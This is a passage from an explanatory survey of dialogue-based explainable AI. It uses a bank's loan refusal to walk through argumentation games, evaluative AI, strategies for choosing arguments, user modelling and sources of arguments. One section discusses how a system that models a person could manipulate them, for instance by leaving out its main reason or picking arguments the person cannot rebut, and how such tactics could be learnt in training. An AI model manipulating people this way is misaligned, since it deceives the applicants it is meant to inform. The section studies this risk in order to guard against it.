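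One example uses a university's records about a man called Victor. The proponent argues that Victor teaches a graduate course, which makes him a full professor and therefore a researcher. The opponent objects that he is also listed as a teaching assistant on an undergraduate course, and teaching assistants can't be researchers. The proponent replies that Victor teaches that undergraduate course too, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers can't be teaching assistants. The opponent concedes. But the opponent could have defended equally well the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant, so the dialogue establishes only that he is *possibly* a researcher.

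Ho and Schlobach separate this from stronger results by drawing the dialogue as a tree, with the claim at the root and each side's reasons and objections branching from it. In all three cases below, the proponent must have the last word on every branch without relying on facts that contradict each other.

| Answer | The claim follows from | Further condition on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | At least one maximal consistent subset | No argument appears twice |
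| Plausible | Every maximal consistent subset | As above, and no opponent argument belongs to an admissible set |
| Surest | The facts that all these subsets share | The tree is finite |

Under the tree conditions, A and F in the loan example produce an endless branch (A, F, A, F and so on). Banning repetition ends the branch, and the refusal counts as possible. It isn't plausible, because {F} is admissible, and it isn't among the surest answers, because the tree is infinite without the ban. But when the bank answers B with E, the tree has only three arguments and the refusal passes all three tests. If the burden of proof is on the bank, it should arguably have to produce a finite tree, since then no objection to its refusal would belong to a defensible position.

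The condition for plausible claims seems too strict. Suppose the records conflict over whether the applicant was working in June, and the bank has a separate rule for refusing in each case. The refusal follows whichever record is right, so it is plausible by definition. But any single argument for it relies on one of the records, and the applicant can defend the other, so no tree will meet the condition.

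Ho and Schlobach also assume that no relevant utterance is left "unsaid", which is similar to an assumption in the EQR proof. If the rules lead in a circle, their procedure may search for an argument forever, so they guarantee that it finds every acceptable claim only when the rules contain no circles. They haven't yet tested the dialogues with people.

### What the dialogue is for

Suppose the applicant finishes by saying, "I see why you refused, but you're wrong." Whether the dialogue succeeded depends on its purpose, and researchers disagree about what that purpose should be.

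EQR requires the explainer to persuade, so this ending is at best a draw for the bank. Persuasion is a reasonable aim if the decision is sound, because people sometimes ignore good advice out of unwarranted distrust. With this aim, the system has to argue for its decision as well as explain it.

People can also find reasons convincing when the decision is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly change their accuracy. Exploratory analyses suggested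 that the more persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Participants couldn't reply to these explanations. An applicant who can reply with a letter from an employer has a better chance of exposing a bad argument, but many applicants won't know which of the bank's claims are false.

The goal of DR-Arg is understanding without agreement, and by that standard the applicant's last remark is a success. *Argument Schemes and a Dialogue System for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar, Hanheide and Parsons, 2024) also gives understanding as the main goal of explaining a plan. An applicant who understands the refusal can appeal, try another bank or wait until they have a full year of normal pay, without giving up their own view. But if the applicant is right about the leave, they have understood a mistake and still don't have a loan. A bank that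 explained bad refusals very clearly could still get excellent scores for understanding.

Rago and colleagues aim to resolve the conflict. The parties start with different stances on a claim and exchange arguments that may bring those stances together. Either side can move, so the bank might adopt the applicant's view. This is a fairer aim than persuasion if each party knows something the other doesn't. However, the parties can agree on the wrong answer, for example if the applicant gives in because they don't realise that a letter would count. They may also reasonably disagree about how much risk a bank should take, and under this aim, leaving that disagreement open doesn't count as success. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) lists how to resolve disagreements and when to end the dialogue among the questions that designers still have to settle.

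### Leaving the decision to the person

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) rejects the usual starting point, in which the machine gives an answer and then defends it. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an opinion and justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, three chose Bluster.

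Miller objects that explaining a recommendation amounts to persuasion, because the explanation contains only evidence for the recommended option and against the others. His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option, usually without recommending any. In his example, a system narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. A doctor who considers basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

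Experiments give this approach some support. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people evidence for and against a hypothesis, instead of giving them a recommendation, made them more accurate and less reliant on the AI. However, they were slightly more likely to ignore the AI when they should have listened to it.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested a harder task. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social media posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group got a single suggestion with a rationale, another got arguments for and against several laws, and a third worked without AI. Each assisted person saw two illegal posts, and the researchers made the AI wrong about one of them. For that post, the group with arguments on both sides saw stronger arguments for the wrong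 law.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant, but there may still be a real loss of accuracy. Taking both accuracy figures at face value, arguments on both sides do better overall when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. That is only a rough guide, because people might treat an AI that is usually right differently from one that is wrong half the time. Sekwenz and colleagues also had participants write down their reasons for each report. These reasons were no better in either AI group than among people working alone, even though seeing good arguments on both sides helped people choose the right law.

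Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy, but did find a change in how much evidence people required. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Their measure was the criterion from signal detection theory:

```
c = −0.5 · [Z(H) + Z(F)]
```

H is the share of real themes that a person accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who says yes more readily has a higher H and F, and therefore a lower criterion, c. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower for those who got a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't differ significantly from those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds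 per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

A fourth group got a recommendation and tools for exploring alternative interpretations, and their criterion was still 0.21 lower. The chance to look at alternatives didn't undo the effect of hearing a recommendation. The same may happen in dialogue games such as EQR and DR-Arg, which present the machine's conclusion before letting the person question it. Word puzzles have low stakes, though, and these participants weren't disputing a decision about their own lives.

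Access to the evidence itself may also matter. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who could open the source documents were good at judging the AI's output whichever type of explanation they got. About two-thirds opened every document. A loan officer might find the payslips and the employer's letter more useful than a balanced summary of them.

The main practical objection to evaluative AI is that it takes more work. Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, and that they may like a more demanding system less. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. A bank that handles thousands of small loans a day might be one such case.

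*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building evaluative AI on weighted argument graphs. The program would calculate the strength of each option from the arguments for and against it, then rank the options. In the paper's medical illustration, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. A doctor could dispute any of the weights or add an argument. The ranking would summarise a large graph quickly, but if one option came out clearly on top, the doctor might treat it as a recommendation. In his 2023 paper, Miller worried that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option.

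Evaluative AI is also designed for a user who makes the decision, which the loan applicant doesn't. The bank could give a loan officer the arguments on both sides, including the applicant's point about parental leave, and let the officer decide. If the officer refused the loan, the applicant would still need someone to explain why.

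## How the machine chooses which argument to give

A bank often has several reasons for refusing a loan, and the one it gives first can affect whether the applicant is persuaded, gives up or finds a mistake. The rules of the game determine which arguments are legal but let the player choose among them. In DR-Arg, a player picks the legal argument with the fewest premises, which keeps replies short but ignores what the other side already thinks. Rago and colleagues study this choice in a system of *argumentative exchanges*, where each side scores arguments privately and they trade arguments until they take the same stance on a disputed claim or give up.

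### Private graphs and a shared one

Each party in an argumentative exchange has a private weighted argument graph, which contains the arguments it knows and gives each one a starting strength from 0 to 1. This is how good the party finds the argument before considering any others. A formula turns the starting strengths into final strengths. The party is for the claim if the claim's final strength is above 0.5, against it if the strength is below 0.5, and neutral if it is exactly 0.5.

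The parties also build a shared graph, which begins with only the claim and never contains strengths. On each turn, a party can add attacks or supports from its private graph. If this introduces an argument that the other party didn't know, the other party copies it into its private graph and chooses a starting strength for it. Rago and colleagues call such an argument a learnt argument. The parties reveal their stances but not their scores, and the exchange counts as resolved once the stances match.

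Every argument has to bear on the claim, directly or through other arguments, and no chain of arguments may lead back to where it started. The applicant's five years of steady income therefore can't both attack the bank's argument and be attacked by it, as they are in the stalemate described earlier. They would have to be included as a reason for lending.

The two parties must also agree on which arguments attack or support which. This is a strong assumption for a person and a bank. An applicant may think parental leave defeats the point about income, while the bank thinks the cause of the dips makes no difference. Rago and colleagues leave the effect of this assumption on real conversations for later work.

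### Calculating the strength of an argument

Their example uses DF-QuAD, a formula that Rago, Toni and two others published in 2016. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters. Two strengths combine like this:

```
v₁ + v₂ − v₁·v₂
```

Two supporters of strength 0.5 therefore combine to 0.75. With more than two, the same rule combines the result with the next strength, and so on. A single attacker or supporter keeps its own strength, and an empty group counts as 0.

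Let v₀ be the argument's starting strength, v⁻ the combined attack and v⁺ the combined support. The final strength is:

```
v₀ − v₀·(v⁻ − v⁺)            if v⁻ ≥ v⁺
v₀ + (1 − v₀)·(v⁺ − v⁻)      if v⁺ > v⁻
```

An argument keeps its starting strength when attack and support are equal. Its strength moves towards 0 when the attack is stronger and towards 1 when the support is stronger. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works up to the claim.

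The published example has six arguments with letters for names. They fit the loan dispute if one reads them like this:

- *approve* (e): the bank should approve the loan
- *unreliable* (a): the income varied a lot last year, so it is unreliable
- *affordable* (b): the applicant can keep up the repayments
- *records* (c): past borrowers with such variation missed more payments
- *leave* (d): the variation came from parental leave, which is over
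- *savings* (f): the applicant has savings larger than the loan

Here the disputed claim is that the bank should approve the loan, so the bank is against it and the applicant is for it.

| Argument | Role | Bank: starting → final | Applicant: starting → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| *approve* | The claim | 0.7 → 0.336 | 0.6 → 0.712 |
| *unreliable* | Attacks *approve* | 0.8 → 0.92 | 0.8 → 0.32 |
| *affordable* | Supports *approve* | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 |
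| *records* | Supports *unreliable* | 0.6 → 0.6 | Doesn't know it |
| *leave* | Attacks *unreliable* | Doesn't know it | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| *savings* | Supports *affordable* | Doesn't know it | 0.5 → 0.5 |

The calculation for the bank is:

```
unreliable = 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.6          = 0.92
approve    = 0.7 − 0.7 · (0.92 − 0.4) = 0.336
```

And for the applicant:

```
unreliable = 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.6          = 0.32
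affordable = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5          = 0.6
approve    = 0.6 + 0.4 · (0.6 − 0.32) = 0.712
```

Both sides initially consider *unreliable* a good argument and give it a starting strength of 0.8. They disagree about the loan mostly because each knows something the other doesn't.

### How much weight a new argument gets

The bank opens with *unreliable* and the applicant with *affordable*. Neither learns anything, because both private graphs already contained both arguments. The bank then adds *records*. This argument is new to the applicant, who has to decide how much to trust it.

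Suppose the applicant gives it a starting strength of 0.2, perhaps because they doubt that the past borrowers were on parental leave. *Unreliable* rises to 0.8 − 0.8 · (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.48, and the applicant's rating of *approve* falls from 0.712 to 0.648. The applicant is still for the loan, so the conflict continues. (Rago and colleagues print 0.32 for *unreliable* here, but that was its value before the applicant heard about *records*. Only 0.48 gives their result of 0.648.)

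If the applicant instead gives *records* a starting strength of 1, *unreliable* rises to 0.88 and *approve* falls to 0.432. The applicant now opposes the loan, and the exchange ends in agreement with the bank. The bank's argument works only if the applicant gives *records* a starting strength above about 0.56. The bank can't see this number and gives the same argument either way.

Trust also complicates the paper's theorem that the final stances depend only on the final shared graph, and not on who contributed each argument or when. The proof establishes that each party ends up with the same arguments and links whatever the order, but it doesn't cover starting strengths. Elsewhere, Rago and colleagues let a party base the strength of a learnt argument on how far it trusts the contributor. The theorem therefore also requires that a party would give an argument the same starting strength whoever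 contributed it.

### Shallow, greedy and counterfactual choices

Rago and colleagues compare three strategies for choosing arguments.

- **Shallow.** The player gives the strongest arguments that bear directly on the claim, up to a fixed number. This imitates a one-shot explanation. In the example, the bank would give *unreliable* and never mention *records*.
- **Greedy.** The player gives one argument per turn, choosing the strongest one that helps its side anywhere in the shared graph. It can back up its own earlier arguments or attack the other side's. If two are equally strong, it prefers the one closer to the claim.
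- **Counterfactual.** The player works out how much each available argument would change the claim's strength, and gives the one with the largest effect in its favour.

The counterfactual player has no access to the other side's starting strengths, so it fills in its own on the shared graph. It then calculates the strength of the claim with and without the new argument.

Suppose the applicant gave *records* only 0.2, so the conflict continues and the applicant must choose between the remaining arguments, *leave* and *savings*. The machine's rating is now the one that may change, but a machine would use the strategies in the same way. A greedy applicant picks *leave*, which has a strength of 0.6, over *savings*, which has 0.5. A counterfactual applicant picks *savings*, because adding it to the shared graph would raise *approve* from 0.216 to 0.456, while adding *leave* would raise it to 0.432.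 These values are calculated with the applicant's own starting strengths.

Assume that the bank gives whichever argument it learns the same starting strength as the applicant does. The results are:

| Applicant's argument | Strength | Predicted rise in *approve* | Actual rise for the bank | Bank's new rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *leave* | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.084 | 0.42 |
| *savings* | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.546 |

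The weaker argument, *savings*, changes the bank's stance, while the stronger one, *leave*, does not. *Leave* attacks *unreliable*, but in the bank's graph *records* supports *unreliable* with the same strength, so the two cancel out and *unreliable* only drops from 0.92 to its starting strength of 0.8. *Savings* supports *affordable*, which nothing attacks, and raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. To change the bank's stance, *leave* would need a starting strength above about 0.74 in the bank's graph, whereas *savings* needs only about 0.39.

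The counterfactual applicant picked the right argument partly by luck. They predicted more than twice the actual effect for *leave*, because they gave *records* much less weight than the bank did. With different numbers, a similar mistake would lead them to pick the wrong argument.

Winning this way also has a drawback, because the bank now favours the loan but still rates *unreliable* at 0.92. It has not learnt about the leave, and it would hold the same payslips against the applicant next year if the savings were gone. An exchange counts as resolved when the parties agree about the claim, even if one of them still misreads the evidence.

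### What the simulations found

Rago and colleagues tested the strategies in simulated exchanges. For each one, a program generated a graph of 30 arguments and randomly made half of the links attacks and the other half supports. It then drew two private graphs of 15 arguments each, one for the "machine" and one for the "human", and gave every argument a random starting strength. Each party used one of four strength formulas, picked at random. The program repeated this until the two parties disagreed about the claim. They did 1,000 runs per setting.

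The simulated human gave each argument it learnt a random starting strength. In ten of the 15 settings, the program then subtracted a fixed amount from that strength, most often 0.2, to imitate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. The simulated machine gave every argument from the human the same fixed starting strength. With a strength of 0, the machine mostly ignored what the human said, and with a strength of 1 it accepted everything.

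The human has the 0.2 bias in every row of the table and argues back with the counterfactual strategy in all but the first. The last two columns come from multiplying the resolution rate by the share of resolved exchanges that ended with the machine's original stance.

| Machine's strategy | Starting strength it gives the human's arguments | Resolved | Human changed stance | Machine changed stance |
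|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to four arguments, silent human | None to score | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

The resolution rate rose from 8.6% to 48.4%, but about seven tenths of that increase came from the machine changing its stance. The rise from 18.8% to 42.2% came entirely from such changes. The greedy machine used the same strategy in both settings and persuaded the human slightly less often in the second, but in that setting it began to let the human's arguments change its stance.

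The counterfactual strategy helped the machine persuade. With the human's arguments at 0.5 in both settings, it changed the human's stance in 20.1% of runs, compared with 13.3% for the greedy strategy. It also picked, 50.5% of the time, the argument that would have had the largest effect on the human, compared with 37.5% for the greedy strategy.

The advantage of the greedy strategy over the shallow one is less clear. The comparison changes the human's behaviour as well as the machine's strategy, because the human is silent in the first row and argues back in the second. The greedy machine could also give more arguments. When Rago and colleagues limited it to four, like the shallow machine, it resolved 11.9% of exchanges and changed the human's stance in about 9.4%, barely more than the shallow machine's 8.6%. With a limit of three, its resolution rate no longer differed significantly from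 the shallow machine's. So most of the benefit seems to come from being able to continue the conversation, which still favours dialogue.

Giving more arguments at once didn't help much either. With an unbiased, silent human, the shallow machine resolved 5.4% of exchanges with one argument, 13.0% with three and 13.7% with five.

A high resolution rate isn't necessarily good. The machine that accepted every argument had the highest rate, but a bank using such a system would lend to anyone who gave it a reason, true or false. The simulated parties never lie, and the random graphs don't specify whether the claim is true, so we can't tell from the simulations whether agreement corrected a mistake or introduced one. How a bank should check applicants' claims, and when it should change its decision, is a separate problem.

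These experiments used only a simulated human, which calculates the effect of every argument, never tires or forgets, and never changes its first score for an argument. People may be less orderly. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their beliefs after every message from a persuasive language model. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted early and then partly drifted back.

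Moore and colleagues also show that the ranking of persuaders changes with the type of simulated listener. They built a listener that tracks a few related beliefs in a Bayesian network, a graph that specifies how the probability of one belief depends on others. A language model splits each message into separate claims, each claim adjusts the beliefs it relates to, and the model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. Another language model scored these listeners 81 out of 100 for resembling people, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary language models told to play a listener. The ranking of strategies in argumentative exchanges might also change if the simulated human behaved differently.

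### Estimating what the person thinks

A counterfactual machine uses its own scores to predict the person's reaction, which works badly if the person judges the arguments differently. Rago and colleagues suggest that machines could model the person instead. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents Persona, a method for learning such a model from the dialogue so far.

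The method considers every combination of true and false for the statements in the dispute. Each combination is a position that the person might hold, and the program gives each position a probability. All positions start out equally likely. Whenever someone puts forward an argument A, the program estimates p, the probability that the person assigns to it. It then updates the probability P(m) of each position m:

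```
if A's premises are true in m:   p · P(m) / (sum of P over all such positions)
otherwise:                       (1 − p) · P(m) / (sum of P over the others)
```

After the update, the positions that fit the argument have a total probability of p, and the others have 1 − p. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

One of the paper's examples has three statements and therefore eight positions. In the loan dispute, the statements could be that the bank should refuse, that the income varied, and that the cause of the variation may recur. The bank argues that it should refuse because the income varied. The applicant's estimated probability for this argument is 0.67. The applicant replies, with a probability of 0.9, that the bank should not refuse because the cause won't recur.

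| Positions | At the start | After the bank's argument | After the applicant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two that fit the bank's argument | 0.125 each | 0.335 each | 0.038 each |
| The two that fit the applicant's reply | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.45 each |
| The other four | 0.125 each | 0.055 each | 0.006 each |

The figure of 0.67 comes from a stated confidence of 0.6. Tang and colleagues convert one into the other because, according to a theory in psychology called prospect theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. For a stated confidence σ, the conversion is:

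```
p = ½ − ½ · ((s − σ) / s)^(1/r)          if σ ≤ s
p = ½ + ½ · ((σ − s) / (1 − s))^(1/r)    if σ > s
```

The number s is the confidence that this person reports for an even chance, and r measures how much they distort probabilities. With s = 0.5 and r = 1, the stated confidence stays unchanged. The example uses s = 0.5 and r = 1.5. The program fits both numbers to each person by trying 72 combinations and keeping the one that best matches the person's answers so far.

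To test the method, Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and kept the data from 184. Each person discussed with an AI assistant whether an invented venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, the assistant gave an argument, and the participant rated their confidence in it and chose one of three counterarguments. The participant then ranked four views of the venue, and the researchers checked how well Persona predicted this ranking from earlier rounds. The table gives the share of participants whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match.

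| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 37.5% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| The same update without the conversion | 32.6% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 45.1% |
| Older method, basic version | 26.1% | 25.0% | 24.5% | 33.7% |
| Older method, with attacks between arguments | 24.5% | 26.6% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

There are 24 ways to rank four views, and four of them correlate this well with any given ranking, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Persona clearly does better, and its predictions improve as it gathers more data. But even in round 5, it succeeds for fewer than half of the participants, and for about one in seven its ranking has a clearly negative correlation with the real one.

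Most of the benefit comes from the basic update. The personal conversion added between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points. This gain was statistically significant in rounds 2 to 4 but not in round 5, nor was it significant when the task was to predict which arguments people believed. The comparison with the older methods, which derive from Hunter's 2015 work, is also somewhat unequal because these methods, as Tang and colleagues implement them, rule out every position that doesn't fit the latest argument and ignore the participants' confidence ratings.

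A bank would find the method harder to use. Applicants would have to rate every argument they heard, and the program can only consider statements already in its vocabulary. If the dispute were about parental leave and the vocabulary contained nothing about it, the bank couldn't estimate the applicant's view on that point. The study also tested only whether Persona could predict what people think. The assistant didn't use those predictions to choose its arguments, so the results don't show that a model of the person leads to better explanations.

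An explainer can usefully model more than the listener's beliefs. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes an explainer that also uses Bayesian inference to update its model of the listener from their feedback. The model covers what the listener has understood and other features, some of which are stable while others change during the conversation. An applicant who knows the lending rules but is in a hurry needs a different explanation from one who is patient and new to loans, even if they hold the same beliefs about the refusal.

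### When fitting the argument becomes manipulation

Tang and colleagues plan to investigate how a learnt model of a person could help generate "more persuasive arguments". Such a model can help people understand a decision. For example, if a bank knows that an applicant already accepts that their income varied, it can skip the payslips and explain why the variation matters. But the bank could use the same model to find which of its weaker arguments the applicant is least able to answer.

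*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation gets around their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

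These definitions are hard to turn into a test. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers the idea that manipulation bypasses rationality. This fits a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty until they donate to charity, but peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. People also often believe what others tell them without conscious thought, and this usually isn't manipulation. So a bank can't show it did nothing wrong just by pointing out that the applicant thought about its argument.

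Suppose the bank refused mainly because of the variation in income, while a short credit history counted slightly against the applicant. Its model of the applicant predicts that they have a good reply about the variation and none about the credit history. A system that aims only to change the applicant's mind would mention just the credit history. That argument is true and relevant, and the applicant can think it over for as long as they like, but they may accept the refusal without learning that their leave mattered. This is manipulative because the bank left out its main reason to avoid a good reply.

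*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) raises a related worry that the shortest possible explanations can amount to lies by omission if they rely on the listener's false beliefs to stay short. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that a planner could deceive people if its explanations no longer had to agree with its own model. That requirement wouldn't stop the bank from deceiving someone here, because the credit history is in its model.

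The counterfactual strategy partly guards against insincere arguments because the machine predicts each argument's effect from its own scores. It is unlikely to give an argument that it scores close to 0, since the predicted effect would be negligible. Predicting effects from a model of the applicant's scores could be more accurate, but it would remove this safeguard. The machine might then give an argument that it scores close to 0 because the applicant would find it convincing.

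A designer could restore the safeguard by limiting the machine to arguments that counted towards the decision and requiring it to state the main ones, whatever their predicted effect. The model of the person could still guide the order, wording and amount of detail. Such a system would probably resolve fewer disputes, but a loan officer can handle those left open. An applicant who has given up for the wrong reason is unlikely to ask for a loan officer.

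The model can also be wrong about the person. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, distinguishes biased user modelling, a fault in how a system represents someone, from manipulation, a fault in how it influences them. It also describes a feedback loop in which personalised outputs shape what users do, and the resulting data reinforce the system's assumptions. If the bank discussed only credit history because it assumed the applicant cared about nothing else, the applicant's replies would also be about credit history and would seem to confirm the assumption.

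The EU's AI Act bans a manipulative system only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduces non-binding guidance on the Act. The Commission gives highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, but says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

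A system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. This might happen if a bank trained its dialogue system to maximise the number of applicants who accept a refusal. Whether the ban applied would depend partly on how much harm a regulator thought the lost loan had caused. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold, arguing that manipulation wrongs a person even if it fails, because it tries to get around their judgement. They report conflicting evidence on whether personalised messages persuade people more.

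## Where the machine's arguments come from

A dialogue game needs arguments to use in its moves. DR-Arg gives the explainer a ready-made knowledge base, and the simulations of argumentative exchanges used random graphs. A bank has to get its arguments from somewhere else, and its lending model may contain nothing that resembles a sentence. The more loosely the arguments are connected to the calculation behind a refusal, the more easily the bank can defend the refusal with reasons that played no part in it.

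### Rules and plans

The connection is closest when a program already decides by explicit rules, as the planner in Mahesar and Parsons's game does. Another example is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that stores goals, plans for reaching them, and beliefs about the world. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) uses a simple version in which each plan has a condition, an action and changes to the agent's beliefs. The agent repeatedly takes in new information, picks the highest-priority plan whose condition holds, and carries it out. A log called a trace records its beliefs, plan and action at each step.

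The dialogue compares the agent's trace with the person's account of what should have happened. It starts with a question about why the agent did or didn't do something at a given time, and each answer goes back a step. A plan explains an action, beliefs explain why the agent chose the plan, and an earlier plan or outside information explains a belief.

In the published example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then on to a drilling site, but only if the terrain is safe. The person asks why it didn't drive to the drilling site at time 17. The rover asks why it should have, and the person names a plan and its three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the site, and the terrain had been safe since time 6. The rover agrees with the first two but disputes the third, replying that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15.

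Dennis and Oren prove that such a dialogue always ends, because the answers keep moving to earlier times and can't go back past time 0. They also prove that if the two traces disagree about an action, some dialogue will reveal the cause. The cause is a plan only one side has, a different order of priority, or information only one side received.

This would help the loan applicant. If the bank's agent has a rule that excuses variation caused by parental leave, the dialogue would end with the bank saying that it never received a record of leave, so the applicant should send the employer's letter. If the bank has no such rule, it would say that the applicant's plan isn't in its library, so a letter would not help. The applicant could then complain about the rules, but only outside this game, which has no move for arguing that the bank ought to have a different rule.

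Even here, the explanation can miss the real reason. In a second example, a robot inspects some barrels when the person expected it to inspect a wall. The person says that the wall has priority, and the dialogue ends. The robot's program ranks the two tasks equally, so the robot can now tell that they disagree about priority, but the person cannot. The person also does not find out why the robot went to the barrels. The robot chooses at random between equally ranked plans, and none of the moves in the dialogue can express that.

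The proofs assume that both sides apply the agent's rules correctly, which excludes a person who forgets a belief or overlooks a plan. Both speakers in the published dialogues were programs. Dennis and Oren picked those dialogues from a large number because they made intuitive sense, and many of the others contained digressions. To reduce digressions, Dennis and Oren propose a strategy in which a player asks "why?" only about things it disagrees with.

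*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens the answers by considering what the person expected instead. In its example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It fetches its own staff card, which it needs for the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that the colleague was not in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer has only two parts, that the agent's own card was available and that it preferred to use that one. The method leaves out whatever doesn't help explain the choice between the two cards. If the person doesn't name an alternative, it keeps every part that matters for at least one possible alternative.

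An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse instead of asking me for more documents?" would get a different answer from one who asks why the bank didn't approve the loan. Winikoff found some evidence in a test that people preferred contrastive answers, but in some situations a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

The method also infers preferences from choices. If the agent had two options and took one, the explanation includes a preference for that option. For the robot with the barrels, the explanation would include a preference that the robot doesn't have.

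### Experts who argue before the user arrives

Another way to keep arguments close to a decision is to make the decision by arguing. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game in which several experts, human or artificial, work out a recommendation together. The system stores their exchange and can later use it to answer a user's questions.

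In their example, a 48-year-old woman has fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. A psychologist suggests depression. An endocrinologist suggests an underactive thyroid, and points out that she has no headache or back pain, which are common in depression. A general practitioner asks both to justify their diagnoses. The endocrinologist cites the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, and the psychologist concedes. They then discuss which blood tests to order. When the other two try to close the discussion, the psychologist objects that nobody has responded to a suggestion to test for the hormone T3. The discussion ends only after the endocrinologist explains why that test isn't needed yet.

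If the patient later asks why nobody ordered the T3 test, the system can give the reason that settled the matter among the experts. Requests for explanation, justification and clarification each have their own type of reply, so the stored exchange shows which kind of answer an expert gave. Shaheen and colleagues built a web prototype and found in a user study that the game met medical experts' needs for working together. They didn't test whether the stored reasons help patients.

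A bank could have one program assess income, another debts, and a third look for errors in the file. Their exchange would be a better source of arguments than a justification written afterwards. But it contains only what the programs disclosed, and a program may have reached its conclusion in a way that its contributions don't reflect. The applicant is also absent, so unless one of the programs checks for parental leave, the bank will reach its recommendation without considering it.

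### Graphs drawn from a classifier

Many lending models are classifiers trained on past cases, with no rules or discussion to draw on. One kind is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result, called its activation. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) showed how to read such a network as a weighted argument graph. Each neuron becomes an argument, and each connection becomes a support if its weight is positive or an attack if its weight is negative. The strength of an argument *a* is then the neuron's activation:

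```
strength of a = φ( bias of a + Σ weight(b → a) · strength of b )
```

The sum covers every neuron *b* that feeds into *a*. The bias, a fixed number learnt in training, determines the argument's starting strength. The function φ turns the total into an activation.

This graph reproduces the network's calculation exactly, but it has one argument per neuron, far too many to discuss with an applicant. In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) therefore shrink the network first. They warn that an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs without being faithful to how the network works.

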